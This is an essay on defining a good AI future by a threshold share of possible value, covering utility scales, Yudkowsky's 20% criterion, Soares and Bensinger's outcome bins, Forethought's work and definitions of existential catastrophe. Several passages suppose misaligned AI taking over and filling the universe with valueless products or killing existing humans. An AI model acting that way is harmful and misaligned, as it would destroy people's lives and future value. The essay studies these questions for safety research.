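# Whether a good AI future should be defined by a threshold share of possible value

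## What a share of possible value measures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the dangers of advanced AI, calls the outcome of artificial general intelligence "okay" only if it achieves at least 20% of the value the future could have held. This is an example of the threshold view, which counts an outcome as a success if and only if it reaches a stated percentage of possible value. Thresholds like this come up in discussions of the very long term, where a civilization could survive, and even do well by today's standards, but still lose most of the value it could have had.

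A percentage of possible value is harder to interpret than a percentage of a budget, because nobody has a unit for the value of a whole future or knows what the best one looks like. To assign a future a percentage, one needs an outcome that counts as 0%, another that counts as 100%, and a way to place every other outcome between them.

### The two ends of the scale

The top of the scale depends first on the cosmic endowment, which is the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Under the standard model of cosmology, the endowment is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. The philosopher Toby Ord puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, containing between 10²¹ and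 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomy paper, gives a separate estimate of about 2 × 10²¹ stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass. Forethought, a research organization that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, gives a round figure of 10²² accessible star systems in its essay *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

The best achievable future, which counts as 100%, is the most valuable one that physics and humanity's starting position allow. Counting stars is not enough to identify it, because the same galaxies could hold flourishing societies or bare rock. There is at least some reason to think a best future exists. Forethought notes that, on the most widely accepted physical theories, there seem to be only finitely many ways to arrange the matter and energy of the accessible universe. If all of these arrangements can be compared with each other in value,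 one is best or several tie for best.

Which possible future ranks highest depends on one's values. Yudkowsky proposes using coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further. CEV starts from all humans and weights them equally. A hedonist who cares only about total pleasure might choose a different best future and would then assign different percentages to the rest. Two people can therefore assign different shares to the same outcome while agreeing on the facts. Nobody can compute CEV today, so a claim that an outcome achieves 20% of possible value is a guess about what a wiser humanity would conclude.

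At the other end, the zero point is the outcome that counts as having no value, usually an empty universe or early extinction. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) stipulates that the total extinction of Earth-originating life is worth 0, and measures other outcomes by the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. An outcome's share of possible value is then how far it gets from the zero point toward the best achievable future:

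share = (value of the outcome − value of the zero point) ÷ (value of the best achievable future − value of the zero point)

Written this way, the share does not depend on the units. Similarly, 20 °C lies 20% of the way from the freezing point of water to its boiling point, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But it makes no sense to call 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C, because the ratio changes when both are converted to Fahrenheit (68 and 50). For the value of futures, one still has to find something that makes equal steps on the scale mean equal steps in value, as thermometers do for temperature.

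### Ranking outcomes and choosing between risks

A ranking of futures from worst to best does not determine what share of possible value each one achieves. Even if everyone agrees that a modest utopia is better than the zero point and worse than the best achievable future, its share could be 1% or 99%.

A theory of value ranks outcomes, but choosing under risk also requires a rule for ranking options whose outcomes are uncertain. The best-known rule is to maximize expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing the option with the largest sum. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* applies this rule directly to percentages of the value of the best feasible future. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and a surviving civilization would achieve 10% of that value. Making survival certain would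 raise expected value by 2 percentage points (20% × 10%). Leaving the chance of survival at 80% but raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 100% would raise expected value by 72 percentage points (80% × 90%).

Both calculations assume that a one-in-five chance of a 10% future is exactly as valuable as a certain 2% future. Ranking futures from best to worse isn't enough to justify that assumption. The arithmetic also doesn't determine what anyone is obliged to do. Forethought states explicitly that one can care how good outcomes are without holding that people must always maximize the good, regardless of the sacrifice or the means.

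### How gambles supply the scale

The standard solution uses gambles to measure value, and it grew out of a puzzle about money. In the eighteenth century Nicholas Bernoulli described the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game whose expected payout is infinite although few people would pay much to play. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) traces what followed. Gabriel Cramer and Nicholas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli independently suggested that people might maximize expected utility instead of expected money, which allows a second hundred dollars to count for less than the first. In 1926 Frank Ramsey gave the first axiomatic treatment of the idea. In their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the version that most economists and philosophers now use.

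Their theorem starts from a ranking of gambles with known probabilities and needs no numbers for the outcomes themselves. The ranking has to meet four conditions, in the version that *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) gives:

- Of any two gambles, one is better or the two are equally good (completeness).
- If a first gamble is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third (transitivity).
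- Mixing two gambles with the same chance of the same third thing does not change their order (independence).
- Very small chances do not swamp everything else (the Archimedean condition). *Projective Expected Utility* (2008) has the exact form: if *p* is better than *q*, and *q* better than *r*, then some mixture of *p* and *r* is better than *q*, and some other mixture of them is worse than *q*.

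The open textbook *Game Theory* (2015) states that, given such a ranking, every basic outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that one gamble ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

The same method applies to the future of civilization. We assign the zero point a utility of 0 and the best achievable future a utility of 1. To find the share of an outcome X that lies between them, we compare having X for certain with a gamble that has probability *p* of the best achievable future and probability 1 − *p* of the zero point. The gamble is better than X when *p* is 100% and worse when *p* is 0%, and X's share is the one value of *p* at which the two are equally good. So an outcome has 20% of possible value, on this scale, if it is exactly as good as a 20% chance of the best achievable future and an 80% chance of the zero point, since U(X) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8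 × 0 = 0.2.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends is arbitrary. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* notes that the theorem fixes the numbers only up to affine transformations, so we can multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant to each. These changes cancel out of the formula for the share, as the switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit did.

A percentage on this scale already includes an attitude to risk. Suppose a cautious official gives an outcome a 20% share on the gamble scale, but says she would much rather have it for certain than take a 20% chance at the best achievable future. She has contradicted herself, because preferring the certain outcome means, by definition, that its share is higher than 20%. She should raise the figure until she no longer prefers either option. The figure will then reflect her caution, so she cannot count that caution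 again when she chooses.

Forethought's example of a "common-sense utopia" shows how much this can matter. In it, a hundred billion people at any time live wonderfully happy lives, free and at peace, with Earth's nature restored. Forethought thinks common-sense intuition would refuse to give up a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction, however good the alternative is. On the gamble scale, that refusal puts common-sense utopia above 0.1% of possible value. But a hundred billion people could live around a single star, so a count of star systems puts it at one part in 10²² of what is accessible, some nineteen orders of magnitude lower. Either extra star systems add less and less value, or the person who refuses is averse to the risk, or human intuition does not register numbers of this size, and the refusal alone is not enough to tell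 which.

### Galaxies, value and utility

Much of the confusion about such percentages comes from treating a share of resources, a share of moral value and a share of utility as the same thing.

A share of resources is the fraction of reachable galaxies or usable energy that a civilization controls. It is a physical quantity, so one could measure it with good enough instruments.

A share of moral value also depends on what happens in those galaxies. Forethought discusses, but remains agnostic about, the hypothesis that the best uses of resources produce more than a thousand times as much value per unit as almost all other likely uses. If the hypothesis is true, a civilization could settle everything within reach and still achieve less than 0.1% of possible value. If several groups divide the galaxies, and one uses its fifth as well as possible while the others produce nothing good or bad,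 the result is 20% of possible value. Even this assumes that value adds up galaxy by galaxy, so that the billionth is worth as much as the first.

The gamble scale measures a share of utility. How utility relates to moral value is disputed, and *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, distinguishes two positions. "Primitive expectationalism" takes the sizes of objective goods as given and requires exact risk neutrality, so if value rises in proportion to lives saved, a 20% chance of saving a hundred people is as good as saving twenty for certain. "Axiomatic expectationalism" requires only that one's ranking of gambles satisfy axioms such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which allow any degree of risk aversion or risk seeking. Someone could satisfy every axiom and still prefer saving two people for certain to a 20% chance of saving a hundred.

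To see how much the figures can differ, suppose that a person's utility is the square root of the share of moral value, and that value adds up across galaxies.

| Future | Share of resources | Share of moral value | Share of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reachable galaxies settled, each producing 4% of the value it could | 100% | 4% | 20% |
| A fifth of the galaxies used as well as possible, the rest empty | 20% | 20% | 45% |
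| One galaxy in 10,000 used as well as possible, the rest empty | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |

The future in the top row meets a 20% threshold when the share is measured in resources, just meets it when measured in utility, and reaches a fifth of it when measured in moral value.

Appealing to CEV does not by itself settle which column is relevant, because CEV concerns what humanity would want, and people have preferences about gambles too. If the 20% comes from how an informed humanity would rank gambles, it already includes any caution that humanity would have about risking its future. If the 20% is an amount of good, that caution has to be added separately, through the rule for choosing.

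A pair of choices in Forethought's essay suggests a way to measure moral value without gambles. In both, the safe option is ten years of life, continuously as good as the best experiences one has ever had. In the first choice, the alternative is a lottery with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad on balance. In the second, the alternative is three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral life for the rest of the ten years. Three days are just under 0.1% of ten years, so the stakes nearly match, but the second choice involves no risk. Somebody who turns down the three days apparently does not think the best possible experience is more than about a thousand times as good as the best human one. Somebody who would take the three days but refuse the lottery is averse to risk. A weakness of this method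 is that it assumes good experience adds up over time, much as counting galaxies assumes that value adds up over space.

### When the ends of the scale move

An outcome's share of possible value depends on what counts as 0% and 100%, so changing either one changes the share even when the outcome stays the same.

The share of possible value that a civilization achieves depends partly on how fast physics allows spacecraft to travel. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that self-replicating probes launched from the solar system could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and about 4.1 billion at 99%. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies a civilization fills, one that fills 116 million achieves 100% of possible value if half the speed of light is the physical limit, but under 3% if 99% is attainable.

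Delay has a much smaller effect. Ord calculates that the affectable region shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, so waiting a million years would forfeit around 0.02% of the galaxies and waiting a billion years around 20%. On that longer timescale, it matters whether "humanity's starting position" means its position today or on the day it sets out. A civilization that leaves after a billion years can reach at most about 80% of what is available from today, but 100% of what remains available when it leaves.

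How a civilization uses energy matters more than either. Stars will only ever convert less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight, while dropping matter into black holes converts 5.7% of its mass into light. The timing of computation could make an even larger difference. The minimum energy for erasing one bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling, so a civilization that waited some 500 billion years might do a trillion times as much computing with the same energy. Ord treats this as an upper bound, because it may be impossible to build hardware that works in such cold. If the bound is attainable and the total amount of conscious computation is what matters, a civilization that used its energy at today's temperatures would achieve about a trillionth of possible value, even if its members found their lives splendid.

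Forethought avoids some of this by setting the top of its scale at the "best feasible future", which is the one at the 99.99th centile of a person's own probability distribution over value. The person thinks there is only a one in 10,000 chance of anything better. This is easier to work with than an unknown physical maximum, but it depends on people's expectations, so a pessimist would score the same future higher than an optimist with identical ethics would. If the best feasible future is half as good as the best achievable one, 20% on Forethought's scale is only 10% of possible value, and some outcomes will score above 100%.

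The bottom of the scale is also uncertain. If humanity dies out, aliens may eventually settle the same region, and a universe without humanity would then be worth something. Suppose humanity's expected future is worth 20 units and the best one 100, and that without humanity, aliens would use half of the same resources as well as humanity is expected to. Forethought assumes that two civilizations that meet would split the contested resources evenly, so it deducts half of what the aliens would have produced, here 5 units, from both figures. The share drops from 20% to 15/95, or about 16%. Forethought also considers setting zero at a universe in which non-sentient AI has taken over and spread some valueless product such as paperclips. If extinction remains the zero point, such a takeover can score below zero, because the AI may crowd out aliens who would have put the resources to good use.

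### Negative, infinite and incomparable futures

Futures full of suffering can be worse than an empty universe, and the gamble scale extends to them. If the zero point is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best achievable future and probability 1 − *p* of some terrible outcome, the terrible outcome's share is −*p*/(1 − *p*). At even odds, this is −100%. If it takes a 99% chance of the best achievable future to make up for a 1% chance of the terrible one, the share is −9,900%. Forethought finds it at least fairly plausible that a hellish civilization ten times as large is ten times as bad, even if a utopia ten times as large is much less than ten times as good. The negative side of the scale may therefore extend much further from zero than the positive side.

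So 0% marks a neutral future, and futures worse than that have negative shares. Setting 0% at the worst possible future instead would be a serious mistake. If the worst future is as bad as the best is good, an empty universe would then score 50%. If it is nine times as bad, extinction would score 90% and pass almost any threshold. A future close to the neutral mark need not be bleak. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that the joy and freedom in a future with a tiny share would be entirely real. Shares also net good against bad. If values add up, a future with 60 points of good and 40 points of suffering comes to 20%, the same as a future with 20 points of good and no suffering, so a threshold for the total treats the two alike.

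A percentage scale does not work if the total possible value is infinite. Every finite outcome, from one happy village to a thousand galaxies of them, would be 0% of the total, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite answer. Using gambles to define the scale does not help, because any chance of an infinitely good outcome would be better than a finite outcome. No probability would make the two equally good, so the Archimedean condition fails.

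Whether this is a practical worry depends partly on cosmology. The event horizon, the greatest distance that light setting out now can ever cover, exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). Current measurements fit an accelerating universe, but Ord warns that his finite limits may not hold if the standard model turns out to be badly wrong. He also notes that if a civilization could extract usable energy from dark energy, the total usable energy would grow without bound as space expands.

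Moral uncertainty can reintroduce infinite value even when each ethical theory has a finite maximum. Somebody who is unsure which theory is right has to decide how a unit of value on one compares with a unit on another. Averaging the percentages treats the distance from the zero point to the best outcome as equally important on every theory. Forethought lists this method as "best-zero", alongside several rivals. One rival fixes the unit by a standard difference, such as the difference between the actual world and one that is identical except that a person stubs a toe. Theories with an enormous upside then get enormous weight, and there is always a more extreme theory to consider. The best uses of resources might be a thousand times better than ordinary ones, or a hundred thousand, or ten billion. If confidence in these theories falls more slowly than their stakes rise, the expected value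 of the best uses is infinite. Averaging the percentages avoids that result, but it assumes that no theory has more at stake than another.

The theorem also requires that any two outcomes be comparable, and they may not be. On theories that count several kinds of good, Forethought sees no obvious way to know whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is over a thousand times better than an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset. Weighing beauty against friendship or pleasure looks harder still. If two futures can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good, some futures will have a range of shares instead of a single one. For example, a future might be clearly better than a gamble with a 5% chance of the best achievable future and a 95% chance of the zero point, clearly worse than the same gamble with a 40% chance of the best, and incomparable with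 the gambles in between. That future is neither definitely above nor definitely below a 20% threshold, so a defender of the threshold has to add a rule, such as requiring the whole range to be above it.

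## The percentages that have been proposed

Yudkowsky's 20% comes from a question he posted on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, he asks what the reason will be, and traders bet on a list of possible answers. To count as okay, an outcome must achieve at least 20% of the maximum cosmopolitan value that humanity could have attained through a positive Singularity, meaning a transformation of civilization by superhuman AI that goes well. Existing humans must also not suffer death or any other awful fate.

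"Cosmopolitan" means that the value need not belong to humans. A person's view is more cosmopolitan if they care about everyone on Earth rather than only their compatriots, and more so if they also care about digital minds. A galaxy of flourishing non-human minds can therefore count toward the 20%. Cosmopolitan value still depends on what happens, so filling a galaxy with paperclips wouldn't count. The maximum is what a correctly executed CEV would achieve, roughly the best achievable future. Yudkowsky doesn't specify a zero point, but an empty universe is the natural choice.

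The condition about existing humans is needed in addition to the threshold because the eight billion people alive today are a minute fraction of those who could ever live, so their fate hardly affects the total. If an AI killed all of them and then built a splendid civilization that achieved 50% of possible value, the outcome wouldn't be okay. If an AI made Earth a paradise for its present inhabitants but filled the rest of the reachable universe with something worthless, nobody would suffer an awful fate, but the outcome still wouldn't be okay because its share of possible value would be minute. Yudkowsky's standard is stricter than a pure threshold view, on which 20% would be enough. It is also a little imprecise. People die every day of ordinary causes, so he presumably means deaths that the outcome causes or fails to prevent on a large scale.

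Yudkowsky makes one exception, for answer L, in which the present civilization crashes before anyone builds powerful AI and the next one to arise is wiser and better at running things. He counts this as okay even if many current humans die. The 20% requirement still applies, but the delay would barely affect it because the reachable region shrinks so slowly. Traders gave this answer a 2% chance.

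Two other answers illustrate what the 20% threshold requires. In one, many competing AIs hold each other in check, and humanity survives with "a big chunk of cosmic pie". The share humanity needs depends on how well it uses it, but if value is proportional to resources, a tenth of the galaxies is too little even with perfect use. In the other, an AI with strange motives happens to fill the universe with cheerful, conscious life and leaves existing humans in an okay state. Such life would be plentiful, so meeting the threshold depends on whether it is at least a fifth as valuable as the best alternative. Traders gave these answers 1.3% and 3%, respectively.

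### How anyone could settle the bet

People could see within a lifetime whether they and their neighbors had met an awful fate. Whether the future meets the 20% threshold is much harder to check, since it depends on how a civilization uses its galaxies over billions of years and on what humanity would want after reflection. A reliable superintelligence might be able to estimate both and announce the result early. But people would have such an adviser mostly in worlds where things went well, and no one could collect on a bet if everyone were dead.

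An awkward intermediate case is a comfortable human civilization that has ended up with 5% of possible value because an AI took everything else. Its members might be delighted with their lives and unable to work out what they had lost. Every answer on Yudkowsky's list is a reason for success, so none covers an outcome that falls below the threshold. A July 2025 note on the market clarifies only which of those answers would win. Under it, the answer about strange AI motives doesn't win if careful alignment work produced the okay outcome.

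For the same reason, the prices do not forecast whether humanity will reach 20%. The leading answer is that something simple just works, such as training an AI on human data and rewarding it for being unfailingly nice. Its 17% price is the probability of that explanation given an okay outcome. Yudkowsky also warns that splitting success into many stories can make people assign it more total probability than it deserves. The market's definition is useful mainly as a statement of what he would regard as a success, though readers soon asked why he hadn't picked a far smaller number.

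### Seven bins and one percentage

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divided the possible futures more finely, into seven bins. Bensinger asked Soares for the probability of each bin under several scenarios. The table lists the bins and Soares's odds for the scenario in which humans never build superintelligence and no aliens or alien AIs overpower them. "Our region" is the part of the universe that humanity could reach before hitting the cosmic event horizon or the defended border of an advanced alien civilization.

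| Bin | What it takes | Odds | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 10 | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | A loss of 5% or more, but at least as good as filling our region with glorious civilizations of merely human minds | 50 | 68% |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling our region with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022 | 2 | 3% |
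| Conscious Meh | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty region, with a lot of conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty region, but not nearly as bad as possible | 1 | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | ~0 | under 0.5% |

Soares calls his numbers rough and off-the-cuff. The ones in the table also assume that humanity avoids what he considers its most likely fate without superintelligence, which is eventually losing its region to others. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would take the region, a 30% chance that misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control. Multiplying the 20% by the 14% in the top row gives a less than 3% chance that unassisted humans keep control and reach Strong Utopia.

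If humans have superintelligence and have solved every problem in aiming it at what they would ideally want, Strong Utopia is nearly guaranteed by assumption. One reader complained that this amounts to asking how likely a good outcome is, given a machine that creates good outcomes. Bensinger largely agreed, and kept the scenario as a baseline for people's answers about the other scenarios.

Soares is very uncertain about how good the future would be if a random alien species took over our region. He puts the odds at 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many advanced alien species are sentient, as opposed to few, and allows perhaps a one in four chance that his thinking on the subject contains a huge mistake. He expects most alien futures to look "pretty good" or "meh" to humans, and guesses that on average they would be a lot better than an empty universe. He expects worse from misaligned AI because he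 thinks it would probably not be conscious or make anything of interest. If people produced hundreds of random, uncorrelated superintelligences, he is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. He therefore expects misaligned AI to lead to something like Unconscious Meh, a universe full of tiny molecular squiggles. He gives Strong Dystopia a probability of approximately zero in every scenario, since it would require something actively working to make the world as bad as possible.

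Only the top bin has a percentage. The other boundaries are descriptions of possible futures, which makes them easier to apply, because one can ask whether an outcome is better than a universe of fairly happy people without first estimating the maximum. But nobody knows where these boundaries fall on a percentage scale. Soares thinks limiting people to human intelligence would close off a huge fraction of potential value. If a universe of glorious human civilizations achieved 10% of possible value, some futures would be Weak Utopias for Soares and Bensinger but not okay for Yudkowsky.

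A reader objected that there is a wide range between losing 5% and losing 95% of potential value. She gave substantial probability to a takeover by a more or less random person or group, such as a government leader or a corporate board, and thought the result could be anything from a loss of 20 or 30% to a future much worse than nothing. The bins don't separate the milder of these cases well, because a future that loses a quarter of its potential value is a Weak Utopia, and so is one that loses 80% if it is still better than the universe of human civilizations.

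Bensinger replied that intermediate outcomes are less likely than they seem. He compared capturing at least 1% of the future's value to working out the first 999 digits of a thousand-digit combination lock. He would be surprised if anyone who had solved such a specific problem didn't also reach 10%, or 99%. He also didn't think a dictator's selfishness would waste much value, because satisfying the selfish desires of everyone alive would take less than a hundredth of the usable energy in a single galaxy, and there would be no selfish reason to use the rest badly.

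The lock analogy is about knowing what to build. It doesn't cover cases where several groups know different combinations and divide the galaxies among themselves. Bargaining or stalemate could therefore lead to futures with a middling share of possible value, even if no single group ever produces one by getting its values partly right.

Soares and Bensinger also differ from Yudkowsky's market on whose values define the scale. When a reader asked what "value" meant in the bins, Bensinger told her to use her own view of which outcomes are better. But he predicted that extrapolating from his own brain would give the same ultimate answers as extrapolating from everyone's, partly because he would want other people's wishes taken into account.

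### The mostly-great future

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that people's values would converge that closely. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they ask how likely humanity is to reach a "mostly-great future", one that achieves most of its possible value. Read literally, "most" sets the threshold just above 50%, between Yudkowsky's 20% and Strong Utopia's 95%.

They think only a narrow range of likely futures would qualify unless people make a serious, coordinated effort to promote the best outcomes. Such a future could still be likely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers tried to build them. The likelihood of a qualifying future depends on whether people with power will aim at what is good and whether they will be right about what that is.

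MacAskill and Moorhouse are skeptical that most people will come to agree on what is valuable and act on it. People today largely agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these are useful for almost any goal. Once technology allows people to optimize for exactly what they value, a life designed for maximum pleasure may look nothing like a life designed to satisfy preferences, and each side may regard the other's ideal as a waste. If there is an objective moral truth, it may strike most people as so alien that they won't act on it. If there isn't, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why different people, reflecting in different ways, should all reach the same answers. They compare the hope that shared human preferences will ensure agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

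MacAskill and Moorhouse also answer Bensinger's point about the satiable dictator by arguing that some selfish desires never run out. A person might want more and more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more blissful copies of himself. Great wealth hasn't made people especially altruistic so far. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% real return. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this is only weak evidence about people millions of times richer than anyone today, but it counts against assuming that the leftover galaxies will be put to good use.

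Trade is more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a smaller group wants as much total welfare as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other accessible galaxy to the minority. Each side would then consider the result close to the best possible, so the same future could pass a 95% threshold on both groups' scales. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of compromise is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if the target is narrow, and they consider cases where the people aiming at the good hold as little as a millionth of the power.

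In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to closer to 10% after encountering some of these arguments, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after further analysis.

That estimate is an average, so it doesn't determine how likely the future is to reach any particular threshold. A 7% expected share could mean a 7% chance of the best future and otherwise nothing of value, or a certainty of achieving exactly 7%. The chance of reaching 20% is 7% in the first case and zero in the second. The average does limit these chances if no future is worse than the zero point. If futures with shares of at least 20% had more than half of the probability, they alone would push the average above 10%. So an expected share of 10% allows at most a 50% chance of reaching Yudkowsky's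 20% threshold, a 20% chance of reaching 50%, and about a 10.5% chance of reaching 95%. With an expected share of 5%, each limit is half as high. Futures worse than the zero point would raise these limits, because their negative shares could offset a higher chance of good futures.

### Drawing the line by what is lost

The older way to separate good futures from bad ones starts with the loss of potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, described outcomes in "Astronomical Waste" that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition of existential risk includes premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development.

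Bostrom didn't attach a number to "drastically". One reader tried to derive a minimum from Bostrom's arithmetic. Bostrom calculates that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years in settling space. A delay of a century would then lose at most about 1% × 100 ÷ 10,000,000, or one ten-millionth of the future's value. Bostrom contrasts delays on this scale with existential risks, so a loss that small is presumably not drastic. This rules out very little, since the threshold for a drastic loss could still be anywhere from a millionth of that value to nearly all of it.

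Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb for action, is vague in the same way. As Forethought states it, anyone pursuing the impartial good should seek to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Despite the name, this standard differs from Yudkowsky's. Maxipok contains no separate protection for people alive today, so a future in which they all die could be OK if their successors flourish. And if losing 70% of humanity's potential is drastic, a future with a 30% share passes Yudkowsky's numerical test but is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Maxipok gives no weight to smaller losses. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes a world government that would cut extinction risk from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian control and lower the value of all future civilization by 5%. Someone who gives existential risk total priority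 would have to support this government, which Forethought counts against the rule.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, found a further problem with Bostrom's wording. They imagine a totalitarian regime taking over the Earth, with only a slight chance that humanity ever escapes. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out the sort of event it was meant to cover. If it does count and humanity later escapes, then humanity's potential wasn't permanently destroyed, as the definition requires. They conclude that potential isn't binary, and redefine an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

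Suppose humanity's future is worth 50 units in expectation, and the regime leaves a one in ten chance of getting back to an equally good position. If the regime produces nothing of value, the takeover lowers the expected value to 5 units, a loss of 90%. If the chance of escape later disappears, humanity loses the remaining 5 units, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord count as a second existential catastrophe. If humanity escapes instead, the expected value jumps back to 50. They call such a jump an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

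This definition measures each loss against the value expected just before it happened, whereas a share of possible value measures an outcome against the best achievable future. The two measures can disagree in either direction. If the expected share is 8%, as MacAskill estimates, an event that locked in exactly 6% would destroy a quarter of expected value. That is probably too little to count as a catastrophe, although it would permanently rule out an okay outcome. If the expected share were instead 90%, an event that locked in 30% would destroy two-thirds of expected value and still leave humanity above Yudkowsky's threshold. Gradual decline is also a problem, because the definition applies to one event at a time. Ten successive losses of 30% leave under 3% of the original expected value, but if a "large fraction" means at least half, none of the ten counts as an existential catastrophe.

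### What counts as a large fraction

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares the available definitions more systematically. She starts with extinction, which she finds too narrow because it leaves out a nuclear war or pandemic that reduces humanity to bare subsistence forever, a permanent dictatorship under which most people's lives are miserable, and climate change that permanently shrinks the population the Earth can support. To cover these, she counts any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This definition only works if premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some views in population ethics deny that, and people who hold them would need another benchmark.

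She then considers defining a catastrophe by how much value an event actually destroys. Nobody could be certain at the time that an event met this definition, because even a dictatorship that looks permanent might collapse. Oddly, the definition could also make helping a stranger across the road an existential catastrophe. Helping changes who meets whom, and eventually which people are born, so it could by chance lead to a tyranny a century later.

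Greaves prefers a definition close to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. In simplified form, an event is an existential catastrophe if

expected value before the event − expected value given the event > α × (expected value before the event − expected value given immediate, painless extinction)

where α is some large fraction below 1. The bracket on the right is the expected value of humanity's future: what the world would lose, in expectation, if humanity disappeared now. Because it is a difference between two values, the fraction doesn't depend on choosing a zero point. If the expected value is 10 units higher than it would be after extinction, and α is 50%, an event that costs 6 units is a catastrophe. If α is 90%, the event has to cost more than 9.

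The phrase "given the event" needs careful interpretation. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. When they discover that it is permanent, their expectations collapse, so a naive reading of the formula counts the discovery as an existential catastrophe, even though the real catastrophe was the takeover. She solves this by counting only what the event would cause, not what it reveals. Learning that the dictatorship is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the discovery no longer qualifies. She also suggests that definitions in terms of lost potential are equivalent to her own, on the best understanding of "potential".

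Greaves thinks that α could be set at 90% and that 50% would also be reasonable. She regards the choice as somewhat vague or arbitrary, and considers this desirable because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. This vagueness is less of a problem when the definition is used to organize discussion than when experts are asked for the probability of a catastrophe, since their answers may depend on where each of them sets the threshold.

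### Did the experts answer the same question?

In 2021 Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risks at organizations including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He contacted about 117 people, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety, and then because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

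Bensinger meant a large relative loss, but some respondents' comments show that not everyone read the phrase that way. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found it confusing because it could describe either the destruction of the world or a future that is great, and far better than the present, but could have been drastically better still. This respondent tried to compromise between the two readings, and would have given a lower probability for destruction alone. Another, who answered 98% and 96%, clearly used a relative standard. That respondent mentioned a remote possibility that people would deliberately salvage a small amount of value, orders of magnitude less than full success would bring, and counted that outcome as a drastic loss due to insufficient research.

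Even the meaning of 100% was unclear. On the question about research, Bensinger told respondents to compare the future with a world that makes an enormous effort, not with what a perfect program from God would achieve. For example, ten thousand excellent researchers might have two hundred years to work on safety before advanced AI arrives. On the question about the intentions of the people deploying AI, one respondent asked which two worlds to compare and had to pick an interpretation.

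After Bensinger published the results, a reader asked him how large a loss had to be to count as an existential catastrophe. The reader said that a future with 99.9% of its potential value could be a fine result in relative terms, but that losing 0.1% of something astronomically large is still an astronomical loss in absolute terms. Bensinger called a 0.1% loss very bad, but not quite an existential risk in Bostrom's sense. He said that losing one galaxy is not an existential catastrophe, because a galaxy is such a small part of the cosmic endowment, but that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies clearly is. The reader thought the 10% claim was debatable, because some people who care about the long-term future might regard 90% of possible value as basically a win, and some respondents might have taken "drastically less" to mean a loss of at least 30% or 50%.

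By his own standard, then, a future with an 85% share is an existential catastrophe, even though that share is more than four times Yudkowsky's numerical threshold. A researcher who thought such a future likely could honestly have given either a very high probability or a low one, depending on which standard they used.

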